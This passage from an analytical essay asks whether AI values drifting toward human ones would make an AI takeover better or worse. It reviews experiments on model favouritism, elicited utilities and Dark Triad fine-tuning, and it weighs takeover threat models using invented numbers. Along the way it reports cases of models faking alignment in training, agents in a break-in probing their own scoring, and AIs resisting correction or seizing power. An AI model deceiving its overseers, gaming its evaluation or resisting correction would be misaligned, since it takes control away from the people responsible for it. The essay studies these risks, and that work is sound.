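| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

A group label alone had much less effect when being generous meant giving up points. Experience with the group then mattered more for most models, and the favouritism extended to strangers with the same label. Three of the newest models split the points evenly almost every time.

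Chen replaced the real logs with invented ones to find out what the agents had learned from experience. In one, each group favoured itself; in another, everyone shared equally; and in a third, the agent's own group favoured the other group.

| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone shares equally | Own group favours the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
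| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

The agents mostly did what they had seen their group do, and Chen concludes that they were conforming to a norm rather than acting on a fixed loyalty. In the real societies, GPT-6 Astra shared equally in 590 of 592 decisions, but its copies had all started out sharing equally, so that was the norm they saw. When the groups in the log favoured themselves, Astra did too, which suggests that it had no firm commitment to fairness. Only Opus 5.5 mostly refused to favour its own side, although it did copy generosity toward the other side.

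Conformity could be good or bad for people. An assistant surrounded by considerate humans would tend to be considerate, but an AI that had taken over might deal mostly with other AIs and copy them. The stronger models also responded to how individuals had treated them, which is somewhat reassuring. When a member of the agent's own group had been stingy to it and an outsider had been generous, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models gave more to the outsider. The four smallest still favoured the insider.

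The size of these effects depends on wording, especially in smaller models. Rewriting the instructions as plain prose removed the effect of history in GPT-4.1 mini. Chen therefore limits the strong version of the claim about history to nine of the OpenAI models.

Chen's groups contained only AI agents. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, divided 64 agents into two groups and had each choose one of 13 ways to split points between two others. The agents favoured their own group when everyone was an AI. When the researchers told them the other group was entirely human, the favouritism disappeared and the agents chose a nearly even split. The favouritism could return if the agents were unsure whether the others were human.

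This is more direct evidence about loyalty than the finding that models often prefer AI-written product descriptions, because these agents knew who belonged to which group. But giving required no sacrifice from them, so the favouritism toward other AIs may be inflated in the way Chen describes. Wang and colleagues think the agents had learned a norm about treating humans well, which restrained a bias they still had. If much of that norm came from post-training, drift that undid post-training could weaken it.

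### Wealth and betrayal in simulated societies

Some of Chen's societies were unequal, which brings them closer to a test of status-seeking. They had three groups of four agents. Agents in the richest group started with 100 to 110 points each, those in the middle group with 50 to 60, and those in the poorest with at most 10. Everyone could see everyone else's wealth. After ten rounds, each agent was offered a free move to another group. Agents running on eight of the 15 OpenAI models never accepted, and those running on six others accepted at most one offer in ten. Poor agents mostly explained that their own group had been good to them.

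An invitation from the richest other group worked better on some of the weaker models. GPT-4o mini accepted it every time and GPT-4o 93 per cent of the time, but several stronger models almost never accepted it.

These agents showed little interest in social climbing, but the test gave them little to gain from it. Moving could only change which group's name an agent carried, not its wealth or its authority over others. Rich agents kept more for themselves than poor ones did and favoured their own group less. In GPT-4.1, favouritism averaged 1.2 points among the rich and 5.5 among the poor. Because no agent could give orders, the test provides better evidence about the effects of wealth than about the effects of power.

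Chen also tested how agents respond to mistreatment. In one set of invented logs, two members of an agent's own group targeted it for five rounds while the rest of the group went along. With 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, the agent later gave those two members almost nothing. With most models, it also gave less to members who had taken no part, and it usually kept the points instead of giving them to the other group.

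A public reprimand from the other members did more to restore the victim's attachment to the group than an apology or the return of the points. With the stronger models, the culprits still got almost nothing from the victim 15 rounds after the mistreatment ended, whatever anyone had done to make amends. Humans hold grudges too, and Marks and colleagues worry that an AI might come to resent people who had forced it to work. Chen's agents mostly withdrew rather than retaliating, but the game gave them few ways to hurt anybody.

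### What models say they value

Sharing games cover a narrow range of choices. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure models' values more generally, mainly in post-trained assistants. They asked each model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then looked for utilities that would explain its choices. A utility is a number that represents how much the model values an outcome. They concluded that large models have coherent values and don't just repeat biases in their training text.

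Some of these values were alarming. By this measure, GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. It also valued its own well-being above a middle-class American's. Taken at face value, these results mean that the model is partial and rather selfish, but does not favor the country where its developers work.

There are good reasons not to take them at face value. A choice between two options can make a faint leaning look like a firm preference. Someone who always picks tea over coffee when asked may not care much which one they get. The calculation of exchange rates between lives can then enlarge a small difference. Suppose a model values saving *N* people in country A at

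*k* ln *N* + *a*

and saving *N* people in country B at

*k* ln *N* + *b*,

where *k* is how strongly it responds to the number of people. One person in A is then worth as much to it as e^((*a* − *b*)/*k*) people in B. If *a* − *b* is 1 and *k* is 2, that is about 1.6 people. If *k* is only 0.5, it is 7.4, although the model's preference between the countries is the same size. A model that hardly noticed numbers could seem to hold a country in contempt when it only slightly preferred another.

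Chen's experiments give another reason for doubt, because the model also has nothing to lose when it chooses between imaginary deaths. In the version of the sharing game where GPT-4.1 mini had nothing to lose, it gave all ten points to one side more than half the time. Deleting a one-sentence reminder that it would receive nothing either way cut this to a quarter. If one sentence can make that much difference, a model's answers to hypothetical questions are a poor guide to what it would do if it controlled hospitals and armies.

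A model can value its own well-being without having a survival instinct. To find out whether it has one, researchers would need to see what it would give up to avoid being switched off, and whether it would still give that up when they described the situation differently.

### Dark traits after a little training

A model's ordinary answers also don't show how easily it could become something worse. Psychologists use the term "dark triad" for narcissism, which involves grandiosity, psychopathy, which involves a lack of feeling for others, and Machiavellianism, which involves a readiness to manipulate people. All three are human traits, and few people would choose to live under a ruler who had them.

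In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) measured Dark Triad traits in 318 people, along with their empathy, moral choices and willingness to lie for gain. They then fine-tuned seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, to answer personality questionnaires as someone with an extreme dark trait would. The smallest training set had 36 items. Lulla and colleagues call the unmodified models "base models", but all had already gone through post-training.

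The team tested the models on a different questionnaire, with scores from 1 to 5, and on moral dilemmas and opportunities to lie. Some of the average results were:

| | Before fine-tuning | Trained on all three traits | Trained on Machiavellianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism score | 2.7 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Psychopathy score | 2.2 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Accepts harm that serves no greater good | 22% | 44% | 54% |
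| Accepts harm for a greater good | 50% | 72% | 71% |
| Selfish lies, out of 3 chances | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Some of the changes resembled patterns in people. The narcissistic models told the most selfish lies, and they scored higher than before on understanding other people's feelings, as narcissistic people tended to. But every dark version scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait the team had tried to produce. The training may have produced a generally bad character more than three distinct ones.

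Lulla and colleagues report that the training also made the models less useful and worse at following instructions, because they had adapted too closely to the short answers in the training set. A model that chose at random would accept harm in half of the dilemmas, so some of the rise to 44 and 54 per cent may be due to confusion. Randomness can't explain the rise to 72 per cent, or questionnaire scores far above the midpoint of 3.

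The experiment is strong evidence that post-training does not remove dark characters from a model. Training on a few dozen answers was enough to bring one out, which fits the idea that a base model contains a mixture of speakers whose relative weights can shift. The experiment is weaker evidence that a model would drift toward a dark character on its own, because the researchers chose the answers. Models trained on the opposite answers had lower dark scores than the unmodified models.

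### How long the effects of pretraining last

Early training might make a model harder to corrupt later. Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AIs to the training text, and these had a lasting effect even when they came late. A model that saw the documents throughout its base training chose the misaligned option 13.2 per cent of the time after post-training, compared with 15.2 per cent for a model that saw them only in the last 1 per cent or so. Adding the documents lowered average scores across seven tests of ability by two to four percentage points.

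After post-training, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs chose the misaligned option less often than a model trained only on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct behaviour more easily when a model has already learned to represent it. If so, training on text about AI villains could sometimes make a model easier to improve. The same could be true of text about human villains, but the experiment didn't test this.

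Tice and colleagues found that good examples did not help prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. A model could therefore start with good tendencies and still be easy to change in the way Lulla and colleagues changed theirs. The models Tice and colleagues tested were small, and their post-training left out the reinforcement learning on scored tasks that leading companies now use, which is the kind of training most likely to add new drives.

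### What the tests can show about real power

A questionnaire shows how the character a model is playing describes itself. Post-training gives the model practice at describing a considerate assistant, so a good score is weak evidence of how it would behave when nobody could correct it. Human self-descriptions have a similar weakness, and Lulla and colleagues note that questionnaires are a doubtful way to measure dark traits because people who have them tend to be deceptive.

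Games at least require a model to make a decision. Before they had interacted, agents in Chen's societies kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points on average, depending on the model. People in Engel's analysis of dictator games kept about 7.2 out of ten, which is similar to many of the models. But people can spend the money they keep, while the agents could buy nothing with their points. It is unclear whether an agent that kept points wanted them or was continuing a familiar kind of story about a game.

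Fine-tuning experiments show what a model can become and how little training that takes, but not how likely the change is in ordinary use. Similarly, knowing that a recruit can learn to torture isn't enough to estimate how many people would do it unprompted.

Even a large test can miss rare behaviour. If an agent behaves well in all of 600 independent trials, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence only that it behaves badly less than about 0.5 per cent of the time. An AI that governed a country might make 1,000 important decisions a day, and a rate of 0.5 per cent would mean five bad ones daily, one of which might be to cancel an election. The calculation holds only if the decisions the agent makes in power resemble those in the test, and if it doesn't behave better because it recognises a test. Tice and colleagues discuss the possibility that a model notices it is in training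 and pretends to be aligned to protect its existing preferences.

Real incidents avoid some of these problems but are harder to interpret. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents involved in a break-in seemed mainly to want to understand how they were being scored in their evaluation. This fits neither a status motive nor a tribal one.

A closer test of power would resemble the experiment in which Bendahan and colleagues gave student leaders more control in stages. Researchers could put an agent in charge of something that other agents and people depended on, such as a shared budget, then let it overrule them, then hide its decisions, and finally refuse to step down. At each stage, they could compare a base model with its post-trained version. Even then, the agent would control only what the researchers had lent it.

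### The profile that best fits the results

The evidence suggests that base models write much like ordinary people, with moderate warmth toward "us", some hostility toward "them" and many everyday human habits and mistakes. This evidence comes from many models and a very large number of human responses, so it is fairly strong on what base models write and predict. It is much weaker on motives, because these averages don't show which character would appear in a position of power.

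Post-trained models look milder and more even-handed, and the newest ones often share equally with everyone. They also adapt readily to the norms around them, and many treat individuals according to how they have behaved. The evidence is moderate because much of it comes from one set of experiments with points, and the size of the effects changes with the wording. Claude Opus 5.5's reluctance to favour its own side shows that a model can resist a bad example, but Astra became less fair when the norm changed.

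The tests showed no strong wish for rank or domination in unmodified models. Before their dark training, the models in Lulla and colleagues' study scored below the midpoint on all three traits, and few of Chen's poor agents tried to join the rich. This evidence is thin because hardly any of the tests offered a model authority over others. If drift undid post-training, the most likely result based on this evidence would be an agent somewhat more tribal and more prone to human error than today's assistants, but probably not a tyrant from the start. The experiments barely tested how such an agent would behave after years of unchecked power.

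## Whether a human-like AI would be better than an alien one

Even if human-like goals wouldn't make a powerful AI safe, people might still hope for drift toward them, because a ruler with some human feeling sounds better than a paperclip maximiser. Some writers on AI doubt this because they think values close to ours would lead to a world as worthless as alien values would. Others think humans are capable of worse things than an indifferent machine.

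### Why a near miss might be as bad as a far one

Yudkowsky's best-known example of value fragility is an AI that has every human value except the wish for novelty. It finds the best possible day, full of friendship, music and discovery, and repeats it forever because it has no reason to try another.

Carlsmith discusses this case and two others from Yudkowsky in *An even deeper atheism*. An AI that didn't care about contact with reality might put people in machines that made them feel they were falling in love when there was nobody to love. One that didn't care about consciousness might build a thriving civilisation in which nobody felt anything.

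A small calculation shows how one missing value could ruin everything. Suppose an AI has 100 units to divide between comfort, *c*, and novelty, *n*, and people judge the result by √(*c* × *n*). The formula multiplies the two, so no amount of comfort makes up for having no novelty at all. The AI uses the same kind of formula but with its own weights, and it spends on novelty in proportion to the weight it gives it:

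| AI's weight on novelty | Units spent on novelty | Score by human standards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 40% | 40 | 49 |
| 10% | 10 | 30 |
| 1% | 1 | 10 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

Whether a small difference between an AI's values and ours is disastrous depends on the kind of difference. An AI that gives novelty a weight of 40 per cent does almost no damage, while one that doesn't value novelty at all creates a worthless world, even though it also differs from us in only one respect. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with a similar point, that Yudkowsky's examples are very particular sorts of small difference.

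A more general argument, which researchers call extremal Goodhart, is meant to cover other small differences in values too. It extends the earlier point about a program that searches for the most cat-like image and finds one that doesn't look like a cat. In Carlsmith's account of the argument, the world that scores highest on slightly wrong values might be no better, by the right values, than a random arrangement of matter. He adds that this is far from a proof, because someone still has to explain when and why the two sets of values would favor different outcomes.

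On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't consider the novelty case plausible, because engineers who could give an AI every good value but one could almost surely keep it from acting until they had finished. They use the case only to show that an AI could share most of our desires and still be a catastrophe.

Yudkowsky also thinks some values matter much more than others. His essay *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three whose loss would be worst. It adds that people might even want to befriend an alien species that had evolved just a few such things. An AI that resembled people would probably have some sympathy and would probably get bored, which by Yudkowsky's list gives it an advantage over an alien one. But an AI could have very human goals without anybody knowing whether it was conscious.

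### If small differences were fatal, people should fear one another

The argument for value fragility sets no clear limit on which differences in values matter, and people's values differ too. Carlsmith therefore asks what would happen if a human became superintelligent, turned a jumble of feelings into one consistent set of goals, and rearranged the galaxies to suit those goals.

Carlsmith says some of his friends would be content with a future of people in experience machines, or with one perfect experience repeated forever. Yudkowsky thinks such futures are nearly worthless. If these friends still held their views after careful thought, Carlsmith says, they would be "paperclippers" relative to Yudkowsky, meaning that he would find their ideal world as worthless as a world of paperclips.

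Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland it doesn't matter which line you take, because they all follow the same route. After that they split, and one line ends in Richmond, far from another that ends in Warm Springs. Similarly, classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Both would give medicine to a child with a toothache. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer a universe with nobody in it.

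Soares expects an AI to end up with strange goals as it resolves the conflicts among its tangled drives. Yudkowsky adds that the world corrects wrong beliefs but not wrong goals. An engineer who is wrong about a bridge finds out when it falls down, but nothing similar happens to someone who decides that only pleasure matters. Carlsmith points out that human minds are tangled too, and that the world doesn't correct human goals either.

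Taken far enough, this reasoning would make you distrust your own future self, since reading a book or falling in love might alter your values slightly. Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and he thinks many people would create a far better world than a paperclip maximiser. If something keeps small differences between people from being fatal, he argues, those who rely on value fragility need to say what it is and ask whether it would also work for an AI.

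One can distrust human rulers without any theory of value fragility. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) notes that a fully aligned AI would by definition pursue human goals, and finds it plausible that no human can be trusted with that much power.

### Convergence, limited wants and restraint

People's values might converge if everyone thought about them for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. In its favour, humans have similar bodies, genes and minds, and many moral disagreements depend partly on mistakes about facts. But classical and negative utilitarians often read the same books and think in similar ways, and still want opposite things when their views are taken to the extreme. Even if people who reflected on their values converged, a ruler might have no interest in doing so. Convergence would help with a human-like AI only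 if the AI's values started close enough to ours and it was inclined to reflect on them.

Human wants may also be limited. Someone whose family was secure and comfortable might leave the remaining galaxies to others or use them for the general good. An agent with limited wants can be very generous even if it cares little about others, as the earlier calculation of shares showed. But the desire for status has no such limit. Carlsmith also asks why developers couldn't give an AI limited wants, if limited wants solve the problem for humans. An alien AI that wanted only a small warehouse of paperclips would be easier to live with than an ambitious human-like one.

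The third answer is that human values include restraint toward people who want something else. Carlsmith develops it in his next essay, about being "nicer than Clippy" (Clippy is his name for the paperclip maximiser). He recalls an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer owned by very slow aliens whose society Fridman disliked. Fridman could escape, but both men agreed he wouldn't slaughter the aliens to do so. Carlsmith thinks being nice involves giving some weight to what others want because they want it, even if you think their goals are pointless.

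He also imagines a sect of people who love paperclips. They obey the law, treat their neighbours kindly and spend their spare money filling their garages with paperclips. Most people in a liberal society wouldn't mind, just as they don't mind stamp collectors. They could live alongside the sect without sharing its values.

Restraint is the most promising of these answers because it works even when values never converge. An agent that leaves other people's lives and property alone doesn't rearrange everything to suit itself, so small differences between its ideal world and ours do much less damage. But restraint mainly protects people from being killed or robbed, so a restrained AI could still fill distant, empty galaxies with something people found worthless.

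However, not all human values include restraint. Carlsmith notes that a utilitarian agent with enough power would in theory kill everyone, since human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure. Many people also care what others do in private, and governments have punished people for their prayers and love affairs. Carlsmith claims only that humans often have an ethic of restraint, or at least that liberals see themselves as having one. Most people have also practised restraint under laws that could be enforced against them.

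Carlsmith makes a similar point, that people have lived fairly well alongside others with different values partly because nobody has been able to remake the world alone. A reader of *An even deeper atheism* was more optimistic. Population growth adds people with different values and reduces everyone's relative power, yet the reader doubted that life would be better with 800 million people on Earth than with 8 billion. By the same reasoning, a world of 80 billion agents of human ability, nine in ten of them AIs, need not be worse for us. This is a good reply to the view that different values are dangerous in themselves. It doesn't apply to an AI that has already taken over, and the reader accepted that warlike AIs, or AIs that united against humans, could turn out very badly.

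### A human seizing power compared with an AI

No AI could have more human-like goals than a human has, so one way to judge how much human-likeness helps is to compare a human takeover of the world with an AI takeover. Davidson (2025) makes this comparison in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* and leans toward thinking that the AI takeover would be less bad. He calls the piece a rough research note and says he is uncertain.

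Davidson thinks an AI would, on average, meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for being selfish when they could get away with it, and people still benefit from doing so. But developers work hard to reward AI systems for being kind and honest, and they can watch a model much more closely than society can watch a person. He adds that an AI could still seek power.

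But the relevant comparison is between the AIs and humans that would seize power, because most never would. Davidson illustrates this with a graph of two bell curves, one for humans and one for AI. The AI curve has the higher average but is much wider, because people know far less about what future AI systems will value. A line near the low end marks how bad an agent's values must be for it to seize power.

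His graph has no numbers, so the ones below are invented. Higher scores mean kinder values, and only agents that score below −2 seize power. For a bell curve with mean *μ* and spread (standard deviation) *σ*, the average score of those below a cut-off *t* is

*μ* − *σ* × φ(*z*)/Φ(*z*), where *z* = (*t* − *μ*)/*σ*.

Here φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and Φ(*z*) is the share of the area under it to the left of *z*. For humans, *z* is −2 and the ratio is about 2.37.

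| | Mean | Spread | Share that seize power | Average score of those who do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0 | 1 | 2.3% | −2.4 |
| AIs, with great uncertainty | 1 | 3 | 15.9% | −3.6 |
| AIs, with less uncertainty | 1 | 1.2 | 0.6% | −2.4 |

With a spread of 3, AIs are kinder than humans on average, but the AIs that seize power are much worse than the humans who do. With a spread of 1.2, AIs and humans who seize power are almost equally bad, and AIs seize power much less often. The comparison therefore depends at least as much on the spread of the AI curve as on its average. That spread mostly measures human ignorance, so research could reduce it without changing any AI.

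### Breaking rules and having bad values

Davidson then says the cut-off line isn't quite the right framing, because whether an agent seizes power depends mainly on its willingness to break rules and override others, and only partly on how good its long-term goals are. A gentle idealist who thinks the end justifies the means might be more likely to stage a coup than a selfish man who respects the law.

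One can add this to the invented numbers. Suppose that the agents who seize power are those whose respect for rules is more than two spreads below the average for their kind. Let *ρ* be the correlation between respect for rules and kindness, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they always go together. The average kindness of those who seize power is then about

*μ* − 2.37*ρσ*.

If *ρ* is 0.7 for humans, the humans who seize power average −1.7. For AIs with a mean of 1 and a spread of 3, those that seize power average −0.4 if *ρ* is 0.2 and −2.6 if *ρ* is 0.5. We can infer little about an AI's other values from its takeover if training can teach kindness without teaching respect for rules. Davidson thinks this could well happen, because an AI might resist correction for reasons unrelated to its other values.

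Davidson expects the link to be stronger in people. Someone who tries to rule the world is likely to be self-obsessed and to have dark triad traits, and may also be sadistic or want revenge. He thinks an AI with alien values would not be sadistic or want revenge, and that developers would try not to reward either motive. But like those who expect a secure ruler to be kinder, he allows that people who seek to rule the world might behave better once they had everything.

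Competence is another reason for his preference. A human ruler might blunder in a confrontation or fail to control a dangerous technology, while an AI able to take over would probably avoid such mistakes. He accepts that a human who listened to AI advice could do as well. This advantage also has little to do with whether an AI's goals are human-like, since a clever AI could competently pursue human-like or alien goals.

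He is more doubtful that future assistants will be as kind as today's. If training comes to consist mostly of automatically scored tasks, it may reward drives such as making progress minute by minute and avoiding anything not strictly necessary. A system with mainly these drives might do little with the future that people would value. The first version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* likewise accepted that an AI was more likely than a human to have very alien values and do nothing worthwhile. Davidson still expects AI systems to end up with goals that people would recognise, because he thinks humans and AIs use much the same concepts.

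### What readers said in reply

Several readers who commented on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong thought Davidson was right only if alignment turns out to be easy. If a capable AI only pretended to be aligned during training, its kindness would not be evidence of its goals. Good behaviour in training would then not justify giving the AI curve in the invented graph a higher mean or a smaller spread.

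One reader collected studies of how older models played economic games. In one game, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65 per cent of the time, compared with about 37 per cent for people. In another study, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate over several generations, while groups of GPT-4o agents stopped cooperating altogether. The reader pointed out that the models had nothing at stake. The results slightly support Davidson's higher average, but they also show that different kinds of AI can behave very differently.

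Another reader argued that an AI takeover was much more likely to cause extinction than a human one, since almost no competent human wants everyone dead. Somebody replied that no human has ever been powerful enough to test this. Hitler needed followers, they said, but a Hitler who could replace anyone with a machine he liked better might have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity. The first reader answered that most of what people want beyond physical comforts, whether it is to be loved or to make everyone cower, requires other people to be there.

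The reply was that AIs might be funnier, more attractive and better company than humans, so a callous dictator might prefer them. The worry is greater with a human-like AI than with a human dictator. A human may have a deep need for other humans in particular, as the first reader supposed, but an AI that had copied the human need for company might be just as satisfied with another AI.

Some readers thought a human ruler would leave distant places alone. One argued that even a terrible dictator rarely has strong preferences about other galaxies, so life might be bad near the palace but quite good far away. Another answered that plenty of people have ugly views about how everybody should live, and that someone who wanted only power would want the distant galaxies for their energy. A human-like AI might also be able to put a copy of itself in each galaxy, and then distance would not protect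 anyone from it.

### What human-like drift could add

An AI that drifted toward human-like goals would probably have more goals that we recognise. It might want friendship, stories, games and beauty to exist, even if it arranged them mainly for itself. It might also feel some pity. Most human rulers, including some very bad ones, have at some time been moved by a frightened child, while a paperclip maximiser would be indifferent to one.

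In the invented graph, drift would pull the AI curve toward the human one. If the spread fell from 3 to 1 and the mean from 1 to 0, the average AI that seized power would improve from −3.6 to −2.4. But if the spread started at only 1.2, drift would bring no such improvement and would just make AIs nearly four times as likely to seize power, because it would lower the mean. Whether to welcome the drift therefore depends on how alien the AI would otherwise have been. If the drift came only after a takeover, the AI might be more like the heir described earlier than like a typical human who seizes power.

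The graph also has a serious flaw, because a single scale of kindness can't distinguish indifference from malice. An indifferent AI might kill everyone quickly, while a malicious one would keep people alive to make them suffer.

Malice is mostly a risk from human-like minds. One of Davidson's readers listed reasons people hurt each other, including spite, envy, revenge, sadism, religious dogma and ideas of justice. The reader thought most AIs would have no such reasons, because making humans suffer doesn't help with most goals, unless people somehow passed on their own cruelty. Drift toward human-like goals could do roughly that. The reader went too far in claiming that most people want somebody to suffer as a lasting goal, but many people do want wrongdoers to suffer, and an AI that resented its years of forced work might consider all of us wrongdoers.

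Human revenge ends when the avenger or the victim dies, if not before. An AI might not age, and it might be able to keep its victims alive or copy them, so even a punishment it considered fair could last for thousands of years. Ordinary vindictiveness, which does limited harm in a neighbour, could make such an AI worse than one that was completely indifferent to people.

An AI's kindness could also lead to cruelty. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples of misdirected concern, an AI grants people's spiteful and vengeful wishes, which those people might have outgrown in time.

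A wish for subjects would give an AI the autocrat's reason to keep people alive, but also a reason never to let them go.

### Extinction, confinement and lasting oppression

The alien AI of the standard argument would probably cause extinction. A human-like AI might do the same, but it might instead confine people to a pleasant reserve or oppress them for a very long time. All three are forms of disempowerment, so the AI wouldn't be safe in any of them, but they are very different fates.

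Extinction is permanent, but as one of Davidson's readers said, a population under a brutal ruler still has some chance of a better future. Another reader thought most human takeovers would be easier to recover from than most AI takeovers, because human rulers can die or change their minds. Davidson answered that a human ruler would ask a superintelligent AI how to make the regime permanent. A human-like AI could be even harder to outlast, since it would have no body to grow old. It might change its mind, but people would have no obvious way to bring that about.

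People might live comfortably, with good food, medicine and friends, on a well-kept planet that they could never leave or govern. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale for humanity to live in such a terrarium when it could have filled the stars with life. Most people would probably still choose it over extinction, and many already don't expect to have any influence beyond Earth.

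People disagree most about oppression. The reader who raised the example of Hitler saw little ethical difference between extinction and a powerless population under such a ruler. Another reader thought the two were extremely different, and that hardly anything was as bad as extinction except perhaps endless torture in a simulation. A third reader thought extinction could be better than rule by someone willing to inflict severe suffering.

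A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on this disagreement. Let extinction be worth 0, comfortable confinement 10 and lasting oppression −*X*. Suppose an alien AI always kills everyone, while a human-like AI causes extinction 40 per cent of the time, confinement 50 per cent and oppression 10 per cent. The human-like AI's expected value is then

0.4 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 − 0.1*X* = 5 − 0.1*X*.

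This is positive only if *X* is less than 50. Someone who thinks lasting oppression is three times as bad as comfortable confinement is good should prefer the human-like AI. But someone who thinks it is ten times as bad should prefer the alien one, even though the human-like AI is far more likely to leave people alive.

A large *X* is hard to rule out, because oppression could last much longer than any human regime has and affect many more people. The chance of cruelty matters just as much as the size of *X*. If that chance fell from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, and the chance of extinction rose by the same amount, the human-like AI would be better as long as *X* was below 500. People who could influence how an AI's values drifted would therefore gain more from keeping out spite and the wish to dominate than from making the AI resemble us in every way.
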